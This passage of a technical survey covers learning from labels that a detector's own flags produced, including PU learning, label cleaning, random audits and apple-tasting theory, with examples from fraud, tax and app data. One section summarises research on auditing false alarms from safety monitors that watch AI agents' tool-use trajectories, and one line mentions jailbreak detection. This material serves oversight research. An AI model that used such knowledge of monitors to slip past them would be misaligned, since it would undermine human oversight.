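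The penalty lowers an untested patient's score more when doctors usually test such patients. If q is 0.4, the score that minimises the total penalty for that patient is about 0.35 when t is 0.5 and about 0.30 when t is 0.9. When t is 0, the penalty is zero and the score stays at 0.4, which is only an extrapolation from tested patients. Chang and Wiens include the penalty to offset models' tendency to favour groups that doctors test often.

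For tested patients, the additional penalty doubles the loss for a missed illness. This does not invalidate the ranking, but it makes the final scores unreliable as probabilities.

Chang and Wiens simulated patients from two groups and varied the formula that determined who was ill. In their main comparison, doctors tested a quarter of all patients. They tested one group twice as often as the other, although its members were ill half as often. DCEM's median AUC was 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that treated untested patients as healthy. Training only on tested patients gave a higher median, 0.815, but its AUC fell to 0.623 for the least favourable formula, while DCEM's never fell below 0.768. DCEM's median difference in accuracy between the groups was also slightly smaller than the other methods'. When doctors tested very few patients, every method treated the groups unequally, and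 when they tested many, training only on tested patients was enough.

The researchers also used real records of 5,301 intensive-care patients, about 90% of whom had a blood culture, and hid some of the sepsis labels according to simulated testing policies. DCEM's median AUC was 0.620, the best of the methods in the main comparison. A model with all the labels reached only 0.633, so the task is evidently hard even with perfect labels.

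SAR-EM did worse than DCEM in the simulations. Chang and Wiens attribute this to SAR-EM treating negative test results as unlabelled, which discards the information in them. The same information would be lost in the checked-flag loop, where the only verified benign labels come from flags that investigators found to be false alarms.

In theory, a detector with a fixed threshold produces no accidental variation, but some may arise in practice. For instance, investigators might work down a queue to payments that score 0.4 on quiet days, but stop at 0.7 on busy ones. Frauds that score between those limits then have a propensity above zero. An operator can also create such variation deliberately by checking some unflagged samples at random.

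### A tax model that estimates its own miss rate

In their Greek tax study, Bourazas and colleagues try to estimate how many fraudulent firms inspectors have missed. Their Bayesian model starts with a prior, a range of plausible values for each unknown number, and narrows it using the data. The model estimates each firm's probability of fraud, p, from the firm's own figures and its links to other firms in three networks. The chance that a firm has a fraud label is (1 − m)p, where m is the share of fraudulent firms that inspectors miss. The model assumes m is the same for all firms, which is the SCAR assumption.

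The labels reveal only the product (1 − m)p. To separate its parts, Bourazas and colleagues assume that some firms are almost certain to be fraudulent, with a p of at least 1 − δ. If Q is the highest chance of a fraud label among all firms, then m must lie between

1 − Q/(1 − δ) and 1 − Q

Suppose inspectors confirm fraud at 60% of the most suspicious kind of firm. If all such firms are fraudulent, m is 40%. If the fraudulent share could be as low as 80%, m is between 25% and 40%. The researchers say the assumption is plausible but that nobody can verify it, because the labels combine how often fraud occurs with how often inspectors catch it.

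Even a correct assumption about the most suspicious firms would not account for the frauds a detector misses. If inspectors confirm fraud at every firm in the most suspicious group, Q is 1 and the formula gives m = 0, no matter how many frauds they miss at other firms.

Bourazas and colleagues measured such errors in simulations with 400 firms, 45 of them fraudulent. They hid 15 of the frauds, so the true miss rate was 33%. In one version they hid frauds at random, and in the other they were more likely to hide those whose own figures looked least suspicious. The table shows averages over 100 repetitions, with AUC measuring how well hidden frauds were ranked above honest firms.

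| | Hidden at random | Least suspicious hidden first |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated miss rate | 19% | 13% |
| Estimated number of hidden frauds | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| AUC with firms' own figures only | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| AUC with figures and network | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The model underestimated the miss rate even when its assumption held, and it did worse when the hidden frauds were the inconspicuous ones. It was also overconfident, as its 80% intervals contained the true miss rate 47% of the time in the first version and 2% in the second.

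The rankings degraded less, largely because of the network. A firm's own figures were nearly useless for finding the hidden frauds because they had determined which frauds stayed hidden. Its links to other firms had no such effect, so they were still of some use. An operator who wants to find what a detector missed should therefore look for evidence the detector did not use.

For the 550 real firms, the model estimated a miss rate of 14% and about five undetected frauds, with an 80% interval from zero to eight. Most of the prior's weight was already on miss rates below 50%, because the tax authority believed that inspectors catch more fraud than they miss. Given the simulations, the estimate of five frauds is more likely to be too low than too high.

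To check the ranking, Bourazas and colleagues relabelled each of the 37 known frauds as zero in turn and refitted the model. In 35 cases, the relabelled firm ranked among the 37 highest unlabelled firms. However, inspectors had already found all 37 frauds, so the check cannot show how well the model ranks the kind they miss. Two of the firms that the authority has since selected for a new inspection may be more informative. Their own figures suggest that they are honest, but the model ranks them highly because of their links.

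### Safe behaviour among the alarms of AI monitors

In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) test PU learning on AI agents, in a setting where a monitor has completely separated the known positives from the hidden ones. The agents are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The monitor reads the record of an agent's actions, called a trajectory, and raises an alarm if they look unsafe. Yan, Gao and colleagues want to help human reviewers find the false alarms.

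They treat safe trajectories as the positives, whereas the monitor is meant to detect unsafe ones. The known positives are 40 trajectories that raised no alarm and are verified as safe. The unlabelled samples are the trajectories that raised an alarm, and the hidden positives are the safe ones among them. Because no known positive raised an alarm, the labelling propensity of a false alarm is zero.

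Yan and colleagues' method assumes that safe behaviour looks similar on both sides of the monitor's boundary. It trains a classifier to tell the 40 safe trajectories from the alarms and finds the boundary between them. It then moves the safe examples towards that boundary before comparing them with alarms, and reduces the penalty for giving high scores to alarms that may be safe. It combines the rankings of several models and adjusts the result using similarities among the trajectories.

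The main test used four combinations of monitor and data, with 510 alarms, of which 239 were false. The table shows the average PR-AUC and the number of false alarms among the 27 trajectories that each method ranked as most likely to be safe. A random ranking would have a PR-AUC of about 0.49 and include about 13 false alarms in its top 27.

| Ranking method | PR-AUC | False alarms in the top 27 |
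|---|---|---|
| Monitor's own scores | 0.534 | 12.0 |
| nnPU | 0.534 | 12.7 |
| SAR-EM | 0.541 | 12.0 |
| Language model (Qwen2.5-7B) rereading each alarm | 0.578 | 18.0 |
| PULDA, the best earlier PU method tested | 0.592 | 17.0 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 0.644 | 22.7 |

SAR-EM, which explicitly models the monitor's selection, was barely better than the monitor's own scores, as expected from the theory when the propensity is zero. The new method did much better. It had no labels for any alarm, so its advantage must come from its assumption about safe behaviour and the way it uses the features. Simply rereading each alarm with a small language model also beat most of the PU methods.

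The study also contains a real example of a class-prior estimate that counts only the familiar kind of positive. To decide how many alarms to protect from the full penalty, Yan and colleagues calculated the same sort of ratio as Best Bin Estimation, dividing a share of the alarms by a share of the known safe trajectories. The ratios were between 1% and 2.4%, whereas between 39% and 58% of the alarms in the four test sets were actually safe. The researchers do not present the ratio as an estimate of that share, but an operator who read it that way would conclude that the monitors hardly ever raised a false alarm.

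In a larger test with 4,054 alarms, 16% were false. When reviewers could read 5% of the alarms, about 200, the new method found 94 false ones and PULDA found 66. About 46% of the alarms the new method selected were false, nearly three times the overall share. Missed frauds are far rarer among a fraud detector's unflagged payments than false alarms were in this test. In the running example, random checking finds one fraud in every 494 unflagged payments, so a threefold improvement would still mean checking about 165 payments for each fraud found.

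## Removing, relabelling or down-weighting doubtful negatives

An operator can also search the assumed negatives for missed positives without manual review. A program, here called a cleaner, picks out benign labels that look doubtful. The operator then removes those samples from training, relabels them or gives them less weight.

### Confident learning

Confident learning compares each label with the prediction of a model that has not seen that label. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe these steps:

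1. Split the data into, say, four parts, and score each part with a model trained on the other three. These scores are called out-of-fold predictions. A model that scored its own training samples would tend to agree with their labels.
2. For each class, average the scores for that class among the samples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count a sample as a probable error if its score for some other class reaches that class's threshold.
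4. Remove the probable errors and train a new model, giving more weight to classes that have lost samples to wrong labels.

Suppose the bank's clerk loses seven in ten fraud reports at random, and fraud is easy to recognise. A good model scores every fraud at about 0.3, because three in ten have a fraud label. A cleaning method that looked for scores above 0.5 would find no hidden frauds. The threshold here is instead the average score of the labelled frauds, which is also about 0.3, so a hidden fraud can reach it. A real model's scores scatter around 0.3, so roughly half of the hidden frauds would reach the threshold and the rest would fall just below it.

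Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every label error if no score falls on the wrong side of its threshold. They also assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a sample's true class. When only positives lose their labels, this is the SCAR assumption.

Confident learning fails on a detector's own misses. Suppose, as before, that a well-fitted model scores all 1,295 flagged payments in the running example at 0.62 and everything else at 0. The threshold for fraud is then 0.62, so confident learning keeps the benign labels of all 200 missed frauds and marks as doubtful those of the 495 false alarms, which are the only payments that investigators have confirmed as honest. If the operator exempts checked labels from cleaning, the method finds no errors. Out-of-fold predictions don't help, because the same kind of fraud has the wrong label in all four parts.

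### Reliable negatives

Two-step PU methods look for unlabelled samples that are safe to treat as negative. Bekker and Davis describe many ways of choosing these "reliable negatives". The spy technique hides some of the known positives, called spies, among the unlabelled samples and trains a model with all of those treated as negative. Unlabelled samples that score below every spy become the reliable negatives. The Rocchio method calculates a typical positive and a typical unlabelled sample, and selects the unlabelled samples that are closer to the typical unlabelled one.

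The next step is to train a classifier on the known positives and the reliable negatives. Some methods stop there, while others use the classifier to find more negatives among the remaining samples, then retrain and repeat. One version stops when the classifier labels more than 5% of the known positives as negative.

A gentler option is to keep the doubtful negatives but penalise errors on them less. *An Effective Flow-based Method for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes an early support vector machine that did this because its negative labels were less reliable than its positive ones.

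According to Bekker and Davis, two-step methods assume that all positives resemble the labelled ones and that negatives look very different. If a bank uses 100 of its 800 known frauds as spies, every spy is a fraud that the old detector flagged. Missed frauds that resemble the spies may score high enough to stay out of the negative set. The method labels the others "reliable" negatives, which is worse than leaving them doubtful.

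Zavitsanos and Paliouras note that anomaly detection can also serve as the first step. But fraud often goes unflagged because it looks like an ordinary purchase, and an anomaly detector would miss it for the same reason.

In *Beyond Myopia*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2023) track how each sample's score changes during training instead of relying on a single score. Their method, Holistic-PU from the earlier comparison, trains a network with every unlabelled sample treated as negative, using equal numbers of positive and unlabelled samples in each batch. At first the network classifies about as well as the best PU methods, but it soon gets worse as it learns the wrong labels. During the early phase, the scores of true negatives fall steadily, while those of hidden positives tend to rise before they fall or fluctuate. Holistic-PU uses these trends to divide the samples into two groups.

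On credit card payments, it found 98.9% of the hidden frauds, compared with 76.2% for the next-best method. Its estimate of the share of frauds was off by only 0.4 percentage points, so it did not succeed by flagging everything. The early rise probably happens because labelled frauds pull up the scores of hidden ones that resemble them. The score of a fraud unlike any labelled one would probably fall like an honest payment's.

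### Relabelling that starts from a language model

The first labels can also come from a language model without access to the detector's decisions. Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025), in *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*, use a language model to sort unlabelled texts into probable positives and probable negatives. They train a separate classifier on the two sets, relabel all the texts with it, and repeat this for five rounds.

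The classifier doesn't treat the labels as correct. Suppose 80% of the probable positives and 30% of the probable negatives are really positive. If positives look the same on average in both sets, and so do negatives, then

average penalty over true positives = 1.4 × average over the first set − 0.4 × average over the second

because the negatives in the two sets cancel out. A similar formula gives the average over true negatives. When the shares are closer together, the formula magnifies chance errors. With 52% and 48%, the multipliers are 13 and −12.

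Asano and colleagues estimate the shares from 50 correctly labelled examples. This was enough for their data, but a fraud detector would need far more. Only one in 494 of the running example's unflagged payments is fraudulent, so a random sample of 50 would contain no fraud about nine times out of ten. The bank would then conclude that all its negatives were correct, and the formula would leave them unchanged.

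Asano and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, including fake news, unsafe chatbot answers and patents for green plastics. Accuracy generally rose from round to round. When they instead asked GPT-4o to criticise and revise its own answers, the answers got worse on the patents and on a protein task. Relabelling improved little on a small model's fake-news labels, which were about 60% accurate. It did improve on protein labels that were only about 55% accurate, so initial accuracy alone doesn't determine whether relabelling will work.

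### Errors that the cleaner must not share

All these methods need evidence that contradicts the wrong labels. If a clerk loses fraud labels at random, other frauds of the same kind keep theirs and provide that evidence. A cleaner trained on a detector's labels and features has no such evidence about the frauds the detector missed, so it tends to leave them labelled benign. Adam and colleagues met the same difficulty when they looked for wrong labels caused by a model's own false positives.

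A method for cleaning labels needs a source of information that the detector lacked, such as new features, later reports or a model trained on other data. A language model that reads the text of a prompt may recognise a jailbreak that a small classifier missed. But if both models learned from similar examples, they may miss the same jailbreaks, so their agreement would be weak evidence that a prompt is harmless.

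### Four studies with different results

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) reported the most encouraging results. The method needs only a trained model and its training data. For each sample, it calculates how training would adjust the model's weights to fit the label, and keeps the pattern of those adjustments but not their size. It then changes the label to the most similar other class and repeats the calculation. If the new pattern is more typical of the new class than the old pattern was of the old class, it flags the original label as possibly wrong.

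Retraining without the flagged images raised accuracy in all 22 settings tested (two networks, each on 11 sets of images with wrong labels), by 11.5 percentage points on average. Removing the same number of random images changed accuracy by less than 2 points either way. Confident learning did equally well in the 11 settings where it was tried, but it required training four more models.

The largest gain was from 48% to 95%, on ten-class images with about 58% of their labels wrong. Cleaning could work there because the errors were random. About 42% of cat pictures still had the label "cat", while each wrong label appeared on only 6% or 7% of them. By contrast, every positive below a detector's threshold has the same wrong label, "benign".

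In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026) got the opposite result two months earlier. They used 870,514 apps, labelled "removed" or "stable" according to whether they were still in the store when checked a second time. A spam app that Google has not yet caught therefore counts as stable, much like an assumed negative. Harmless apps can also be labelled "removed", because some developers withdraw their own apps.

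The study used three cleaners. One flagged unusual apps, one flagged apps whose nearest neighbours mostly had the opposite label, and one flagged apps whose label contradicted an out-of-fold prediction. Removing the apps that any of them flagged lowered the AUC by between 0.0003 and 0.023 from a baseline of 0.793. Flipping the labels of apps that all three flagged changed the AUC by between −0.0055 and +0.0001.

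Dobles Montalvan and colleagues nevertheless argue that the flagged labels are systematically inconsistent. When they trained a model only on the apps that all three cleaners flagged, its AUC on the test data was 0.25, so it ranked apps roughly backwards. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the cleaners select apps whose labels go against the usual pattern. A model trained on such apps would learn a reversed pattern even if every label were right.

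Better evidence comes from two outside malware scanners. Flagged "removed" apps were less than half as common as expected among the removals that the scanners most strongly confirmed as malicious. For "stable" apps, the comparison was uninformative once the researchers allowed for app age, so there is no independent evidence that the cleaners found uncaught spam.

An older study, *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (Croft, Babar and Chen, 2022), comes closest to the case of missed positives. It predicted which source files of the Firefox browser contained security flaws, and counted files without a reported flaw as clean. Over 22 releases there were 443 reported flaws, and the researchers traced another 1,815 that developers had fixed without announcing or had found only later.

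Confident learning found 11% of the files with these hidden flaws, and a two-step method found 56%, but 96% or 97% of the files they marked as suspect had no known flaw. The table shows the results when Croft and colleagues trained on the cleaned data and predicted flaws in a later release.

| Treatment of files labelled clean | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all labels | 0.704 | 57.8% | 2.7% |
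| Confident learning, remove doubtful files | 0.717 | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Confident learning, relabel doubtful files as flawed | 0.704 | 55.5% | 3.0% |
| Keep only reliable negatives | 0.734 | 59.4% | 3.2% |
| Use reliable negatives to relabel the rest | 0.773 | 66.5% | 3.0% |
| Add the hidden flaws that the researchers traced | 0.886 | 73.0% | 10.0% |

Only the two treatments based on reliable negatives improved the AUC by more than chance would explain. Even the better of the two improved it by well under half as much as knowing the hidden flaws did.

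The next table sets the four studies side by side.

| Study | Source of the wrong labels | Effect of cleaning | Labels used for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Random changes, human mistakes, web pages | Accuracy rose in all 22 settings | Standard test labels |
| Dobles Montalvan and colleagues | Uncaught violations and voluntary withdrawals | No useful gain | Same kinds of error as in training |
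| Croft and colleagues | Flaws not yet found or announced | Recall fell or rose, depending on the method | Included traced hidden flaws |
| Asano and colleagues | A language model's mistakes | Accuracy generally rose | Original labels of the data sets |

### How far the type of error explains the difference

Li and colleagues' results allow a fairly direct comparison between random and human errors. The next table shows how many points of accuracy one of their two networks lost when trained on wrong labels instead of correct ones, and how many it regained when they removed the flagged images.

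| Images | Wrong labels | Points lost | Points regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | 20%, random | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| 10 classes | 17%, human | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| 100 classes | 20%, random | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 100 classes | 60%, random | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| 100 classes | 40%, human | 21.9 | 6.8 |

Cleaning recovered about 90% or more of the loss from random errors, but only 62% and 31% of the loss from human errors. People tend to confuse similar things, and in the 100-class images the method found only 28% of the human errors between closely related classes, compared with 54% of the others. A detector's misses are likely to be hard to find too, because they are the positives that look most benign to it.

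But cleaning still helped with human errors, so this alone can't explain why it failed on Google Play. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues point out that the test labels there may be another cause. If a model trained on cleaned data correctly recognises an uncaught spam app, the prediction counts as a mistake because the app is still labelled stable in the test data. They add that the cleaners removed many difficult but useful examples. The apps that all three cleaners flagged also made up under 1% of the data, too few to change the AUC much even if all their labels were wrong.

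The effect on recall also depends on the cleaning method. On the same Firefox files, with the same hidden flaws, confident learning lowered recall and reliable negatives raised it. Croft and colleagues suggest that confident learning did badly because it needs the classes to be clearly separate.

The existing results can't be used to separate these explanations, because the studies differ in their data, cleaners and test labels all at once. Testing the Google Play models on manually reviewed apps would show whether the test labels hid an improvement. None of the four studies tested the case that matters most here, which is cleaning labels that came from an earlier detector's threshold.

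Another difficulty is that when positives are rare, most of the negatives a method flags may be correctly labelled. On images with entirely correct labels, Li and colleagues' method flagged between almost none and about 1%, depending on the images and the network. At 1%, it would wrongly flag 990 of the running example's 99,000 honest payments. Even if it also found all 200 missed frauds, about five in six of its flags would be wrong. Dropping those 990 payments would do little harm, but relabelling them as fraud would more than double the number of fraud labels.

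### What to do with a borderline sample

The earlier example of twenty groups in a line shows how each choice moves the new detector's boundary. Group 9 is the borderline case. It is 90% positive but lies just outside the flagged region and is labelled benign. The detector again blends each group's labels with its neighbours'. If the operator drops or down-weights a group, the other weights in the blend increase to compensate.

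| Choice for group 9 | Score of group 8 | Score of group 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep as benign | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| Keep at half weight | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Soften the label to 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.475 |
| Drop | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Relabel as positive | 0.925 | 0.725 |

With a threshold of 0.7, keeping the benign labels makes the detector lose group 8, which is how the collapse began in the earlier example. Softening, dropping or relabelling prevents this, but only relabelling also adds group 9. With a threshold of 0.4, softening or dropping is enough to add group 9.

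Down-weighting and softening have different effects on a flexible model that doesn't blend neighbouring groups. At half weight, every label in group 9 is still benign, so the best score for the group is still 0. A soft label of 0.5 makes the best score 0.5, but the operator needs some basis for choosing that value, and a flexible cleaner trained on the old labels would give 0. If the operator drops the group, a flexible model has no data there, and its score depends on how it extrapolates from other groups.

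Dropping samples is the more cautious choice when the evidence is weak, and ADAPT drops files with middling scores. Dropping can still bias a detector if the cleaner removes more samples from one class than the other. On Google Play, the cleaner based on out-of-fold predictions flagged 39% of the stable apps and 24% of the removed ones. After those apps were dropped from training, recall rose from 70% to 75% and precision fell from 76% to 73%. An operator who looked only at recall could mistake this shift in the decision boundary for successful cleaning.

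Relabelling has the largest effect, whether it helps or harms. If group 9 were really benign, relabelling it would produce 100 false alarms at a threshold of 0.7. In the checked-flag loop, investigators would clear those samples, so they would be labelled correctly in the next round. In the self-training loop, nobody would check them, so the detector would keep labelling them positive.

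## Checking a random share of unflagged samples

Cleaning methods can only estimate which assumed negatives are wrong. An operator with capacity for some extra checks can instead pick unflagged samples at random and find out whether each one is actually benign. This is a random audit, provided the operator knows every sample's chance of selection.

### Test sets labelled by the loop

In the checked-flag loop, a detector always has a recall of 100% on the labels it helped to collect. This is most harmful when an operator uses those labels to compare two detectors. Suppose the bank trains a new detector with extra features. The new detector finds 760 of the 800 known frauds and 150 of the 200 that the old one missed, and it raises 495 false alarms, the same number as the old one.

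| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on the loop's labels | 100% | 95% |
| True recall | 80% | 91% |
| False-positive rate on the loop's labels | 0.50% | 0.65% |
| True false-positive rate | 0.50% | 0.50% |

On these labels, the new detector looks worse on both measures because the 150 extra frauds it catches count as false alarms, so the bank would keep the old one.

Tittelfitz (2023), in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise*, measured how much missed fraud inflates the false-positive rate at Amazon's cloud business. The data were account registrations up to 1 January of one year. The incomplete labels counted accounts as fraudulent only if Amazon had marked them by that date, so accounts marked later counted as benign. Tittelfitz used the complete labels to find the thresholds at which a classifier flagged 1%, 2%, 4% and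 8% of honest accounts. The table shows the false-positive rates at those thresholds on the incomplete labels, with and without cleaning.

| Treatment of the test labels | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 4% | True rate 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 2.9% | 4.5% | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| Confident learning | 2.3% | 3.9% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Vote of several small models | 0.2% | 0.7% | 2.8% | 7.4% |
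| Cleaning by the tested model itself | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 5.9% |

An operator who wanted a rate of 1% but measured 2.9% would raise the threshold and let more fraud through. If the operator measured 0.0% instead, they would lower the threshold and turn away many more honest customers than intended.

In the last row, the model relabels the highest-scoring benign accounts as fraud until the number of frauds matches the known total. Tittelfitz proves that this always underestimates the false-positive rate and overestimates recall, and that no other cleaner with the correct total and the same number of mistakes gives a lower false-positive rate. In the running example, suppose the bank knows it has 1,000 frauds but has labels for only 800, and it lets the old detector relabel 200 more as fraud. If the bank doesn't exempt payments that investigators have cleared, the detector picks 200 of its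 own false alarms. The measured false-positive rate falls from 0.5% to 0.3%. Measured recall stays at 100%, because the 200 frauds the detector missed still count as benign.

The small models did better because each trained on a separate slice of the data, so their mistakes overlapped less with the tested model's. They still gave a false-positive rate of 0.2% when the true rate was 1%. On public data about online card payments, with 30% of the fraud labels removed, their estimates were almost exactly right, while the model that cleaned its own labels gave 0.5% instead of 1%. In another card data set, only 0.18% of payments were fraudulent, and every method came close, as did leaving the labels uncleaned. When fraud is that rare, missed frauds are too few to affect the false-positive rate much, though they can still distort recall badly.

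The last two methods in the table also need the true total number of frauds, which Tittelfitz suggests getting from historical figures or from experts who relabel a sample.

### How many missed positives an audit finds

Suppose the bank draws 2,000 of its 98,705 unflagged payments at random, and investigators check them all. The 200 missed frauds are 0.2% of the pool, so the audit finds about four. Each sampled payment represents about 49.35 payments in the pool (98,705 / 2,000), so four frauds give an estimate of 197 missed frauds.

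The estimate is right on average but very imprecise. The number of frauds found varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2, and multiplying by 49 gives a standard error of about 98. A bank that finds exactly four can be 95% confident only that it missed between about 54 and 505 frauds, which puts its recall between 61% and 94%. This range rules out the 100% recall measured on the loop's labels, but it is too wide to tell a good detector from a mediocre one.

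The standard error falls slowly as the number of checks grows. Halving it takes about 7,600 checks, and reducing it to 20 takes about 33,000, a third of all the unflagged payments. If the detector's recall is steady, pooling results across rounds requires fewer checks in each round. Twelve rounds of 2,000 checks give the average number of missed frauds per round with a standard error of about 28, but this average would hide a sudden drop in recall in the last round.

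The bank might try to do better by looking where missed frauds are most common. Suppose the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged payments contain 120 of the 200 missed frauds, and the other 93,705 contain 80. The table compares four ways of allocating 2,000 checks.

| Checks among the top 5,000 | Checks among the rest | Missed frauds found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
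| About 101 (drawn from the whole pool) | About 1,899 | 4 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 25 | 89 |
| 437 | 1,563 | 12 | 77 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 48 | No estimate for the rest |

Splitting the checks equally finds six times as many frauds as the simple audit but only reduces the standard error from 98 to 89. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring payments, which contribute a standard error of 86, compared with 22 for the top 5,000 (√(86² + 22²) = 89). A thousand checks among the low-scoring payments find 0.85 frauds on average, and about 43% of such audits would find none. The estimate for that group would be 0 if the audit found no frauds and 94 if it found one.

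The allocation in the third row has the smallest standard error possible with 2,000 checks. Each group's share of the checks is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels, which the bank would have to guess from earlier rounds. Most of the checks go to the payments least likely to be fraudulent, so this allocation finds only half as many frauds as the equal split.

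Using every check on the top 5,000 finds the most frauds and gives a precise estimate for that group, 120 with a standard error of 13. A bank that took this for the total would calculate its recall as 87% instead of 80% and would not learn of the other 80 frauds. Checks near the threshold supply training examples, but a bank that also needs to measure what its detector misses has to budget for checks across all unflagged samples as well.

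### Audited samples in training

Before training on the audited payments, the bank has to correct for how it chose them. It weights every checked payment by one divided by its chance of being checked, and leaves out unchecked payments. With the equal split, the weights are as follows.

| Payments | Number | Chance of a check | Weight | Frauds found, on average | Frauds after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
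| Flagged | 1,295 | 100% | 1 | 800 | 800 |
| Top 5,000 unflagged | 5,000 | 20% | 5 | 24 | 120 |
| Other unflagged | 93,705 | 1.07% | 93.7 | 0.85 | 80 |

The weighted total is 1,000, the true number of frauds. The same weighting works for the training penalty. If a payment's penalty is ℓ and its chance of a check is q, the payment contributes ℓ/q with probability q and nothing otherwise, which averages to ℓ. The total penalty that training minimises is therefore, on average, the same as it would be if every label were correct.

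This works only if q is above zero everywhere. The audit gives every fraud below the threshold at least a 1% chance of a fraud label, which removes the zero propensities that made the earlier methods fail. In the two-worlds example, even the simple audit would check about ten of the 500 purchases and find about four frauds in one world and none in the other.

Leaving out the unchecked payments discards information about ordinary customers. The bank can keep them as benign and cancel the hidden frauds among them with the negative weights described earlier for known propensities. A found fraud that had a 20% chance of being checked then counts 5 times as fraud and −4 times as benign.

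Large weights make training unstable, since a single fraud from the low-scoring group counts 94 times. Capping the weight at, for example, 20 for both frauds and legitimate payments would reduce that group's influence without changing the share of fraud within it. A very flexible model with all the old detector's features hardly needs the weights. The chance of a check depends only on those features, so among checked payments with the same features, the share of fraud is correct with or without weights. The weights matter more for a model too simple to fit each region of the feature space separately, and they are essential for measuring recall. The bank should also set aside some audited payments for testing, since a model may have memorised the ones it trained on.

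### Apple tasting and the rate of checking

An operator also has to decide how often to check unflagged samples. The standard theory of this choice is apple tasting, a packing-line problem in which a learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) studied learners that occasionally taste an apple they would otherwise have skipped.

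Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, describe one of the resulting rules. The learner checks a sample that it would normally leave alone with probability

√((m + 1) / t)

Here t is the number of apples the learner has tasted so far, and m is the number of mistakes it has made. After 400 tastings and 3 mistakes, the probability is √(4/400), or 10%. If the learner makes no more mistakes, the probability falls to 2% after 10,000 tastings.

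Brantley and colleagues count errors of both kinds among the checked samples. By that count, the running example's detector has made 495 mistakes in 1,295 checks before any audit, and under the rule the bank would check √(496/1,295), or 62%, of its unflagged payments. The rule evidently suits problems in which a learner soon stops making mistakes, which is not true of most fraud detection.

The researchers used apple tasting to reduce the number of expert labels needed for text. A cheap set of rules labels each word, and a classifier predicts whether an expert would disagree. If it predicts agreement, nobody asks the expert, so the classifier never learns when that prediction is wrong. The researchers kept a separate tally for each label and had to check common labels more often than apple tasting prescribes, because the rare disagreements they wanted to find were among those. They report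 that the method needed significantly fewer expert labels for comparable or better accuracy, and that removing apple tasting made it less effective.

A version with a fixed checking rate shows where the square root comes from (proof in Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023, *Apple Tasting*). Suppose a learner would make at most M₊ false alarms and miss at most M₋ positives over T samples if it saw every label. Instead, it sees labels only for the samples it flags and a random share q of the rest.

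The random checks cost at most Tq wasted checks. Each lesson from a missed positive now takes about 1/q misses, because the learner has to wait until one happens to be checked, so the misses number at most about M₋/q. The sum Tq + M₋/q is smallest when q = √(M₋/T), and the expected number of mistakes is then at most

M₊ + 2√(T · M₋)

With T = 100,000 and M₋ = 10, the best checking rate is 1%. This results in up to 1,000 wasted checks and about 1,000 missed positives, in addition to the M₊ false alarms.

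This calculation treats a wasted check and a missed positive as equally bad. If a missed fraud costs as much as 25 checks, the rate becomes √(25 × 10 / 100,000), or 5%. The bank would then waste up to 5,000 checks but miss only about 200 frauds.

### What the later theory guarantees

The proof assumes that some rule available to the learner fits every label perfectly. Raman and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the lowest achievable expected number of mistakes either stays constant as T grows, grows like √T, or grows in proportion to T.

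Rare positives usually belong to the √T case. Suppose exactly one kind of payment is fraudulent and the bank has to find out which. A learner that sees every label makes at most one mistake, because the first fraud identifies the fraudulent kind. A learner that sees labels only for the payments it checks has to keep testing kinds that have so far looked honest. If instead exactly one kind is honest, a learner that flags everything finds that kind after one false alarm. The two problems are equally simple when every label is visible, but one-sided labels make only the first one hard.

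Raman and colleagues also cover noisy labels, where no available rule is perfect and the learner is compared with the best one. The expected number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule is at least √(LT/8) and at most 3√(LT ln T). L is the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner when it sees every label and some rule fits perfectly. Their algorithm divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it, the same correction as the audit weights.

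The upper limit is not informative for the running example. Even with L = 1 and T = 100,000, it allows about 3,200 extra mistakes, whereas a detector that flags nothing makes only 1,000. The limit grows more slowly than the number of frauds, so it would become informative over a long enough period. However, the fraudsters would have changed their methods by then, and the limit would still compare the detector with one fixed rule.

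*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proves that when some rule fits perfectly, any problem learnable with random checks is also learnable without them. The limit on mistakes is of order √(LT log T) without random checks, compared with √(LT) with them.

Raman and colleagues had already shown how this can work when L is 1. For each candidate rule, the learner counts the unchecked samples that the rule would flag. Once a count reaches √T, the learner checks the next sample that rule would flag. Over 10,000 samples, it makes at most 201 mistakes. But each sample's chance of being checked is either 0 or 1, so an operator could not use the weights above to estimate recall from these checks.

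*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that chooses the order in which it handles a known set of n samples, as investigators might with a backlog. If some rule fits perfectly, there are now four possible growth rates for mistakes: constant, growing but no faster than log n, roughly √n, and proportional to n. With noisy labels, only the last two remain. Choosing the order can therefore greatly slow the growth of mistakes when labels are clean, but it gives no comparable improvement when they are noisy.

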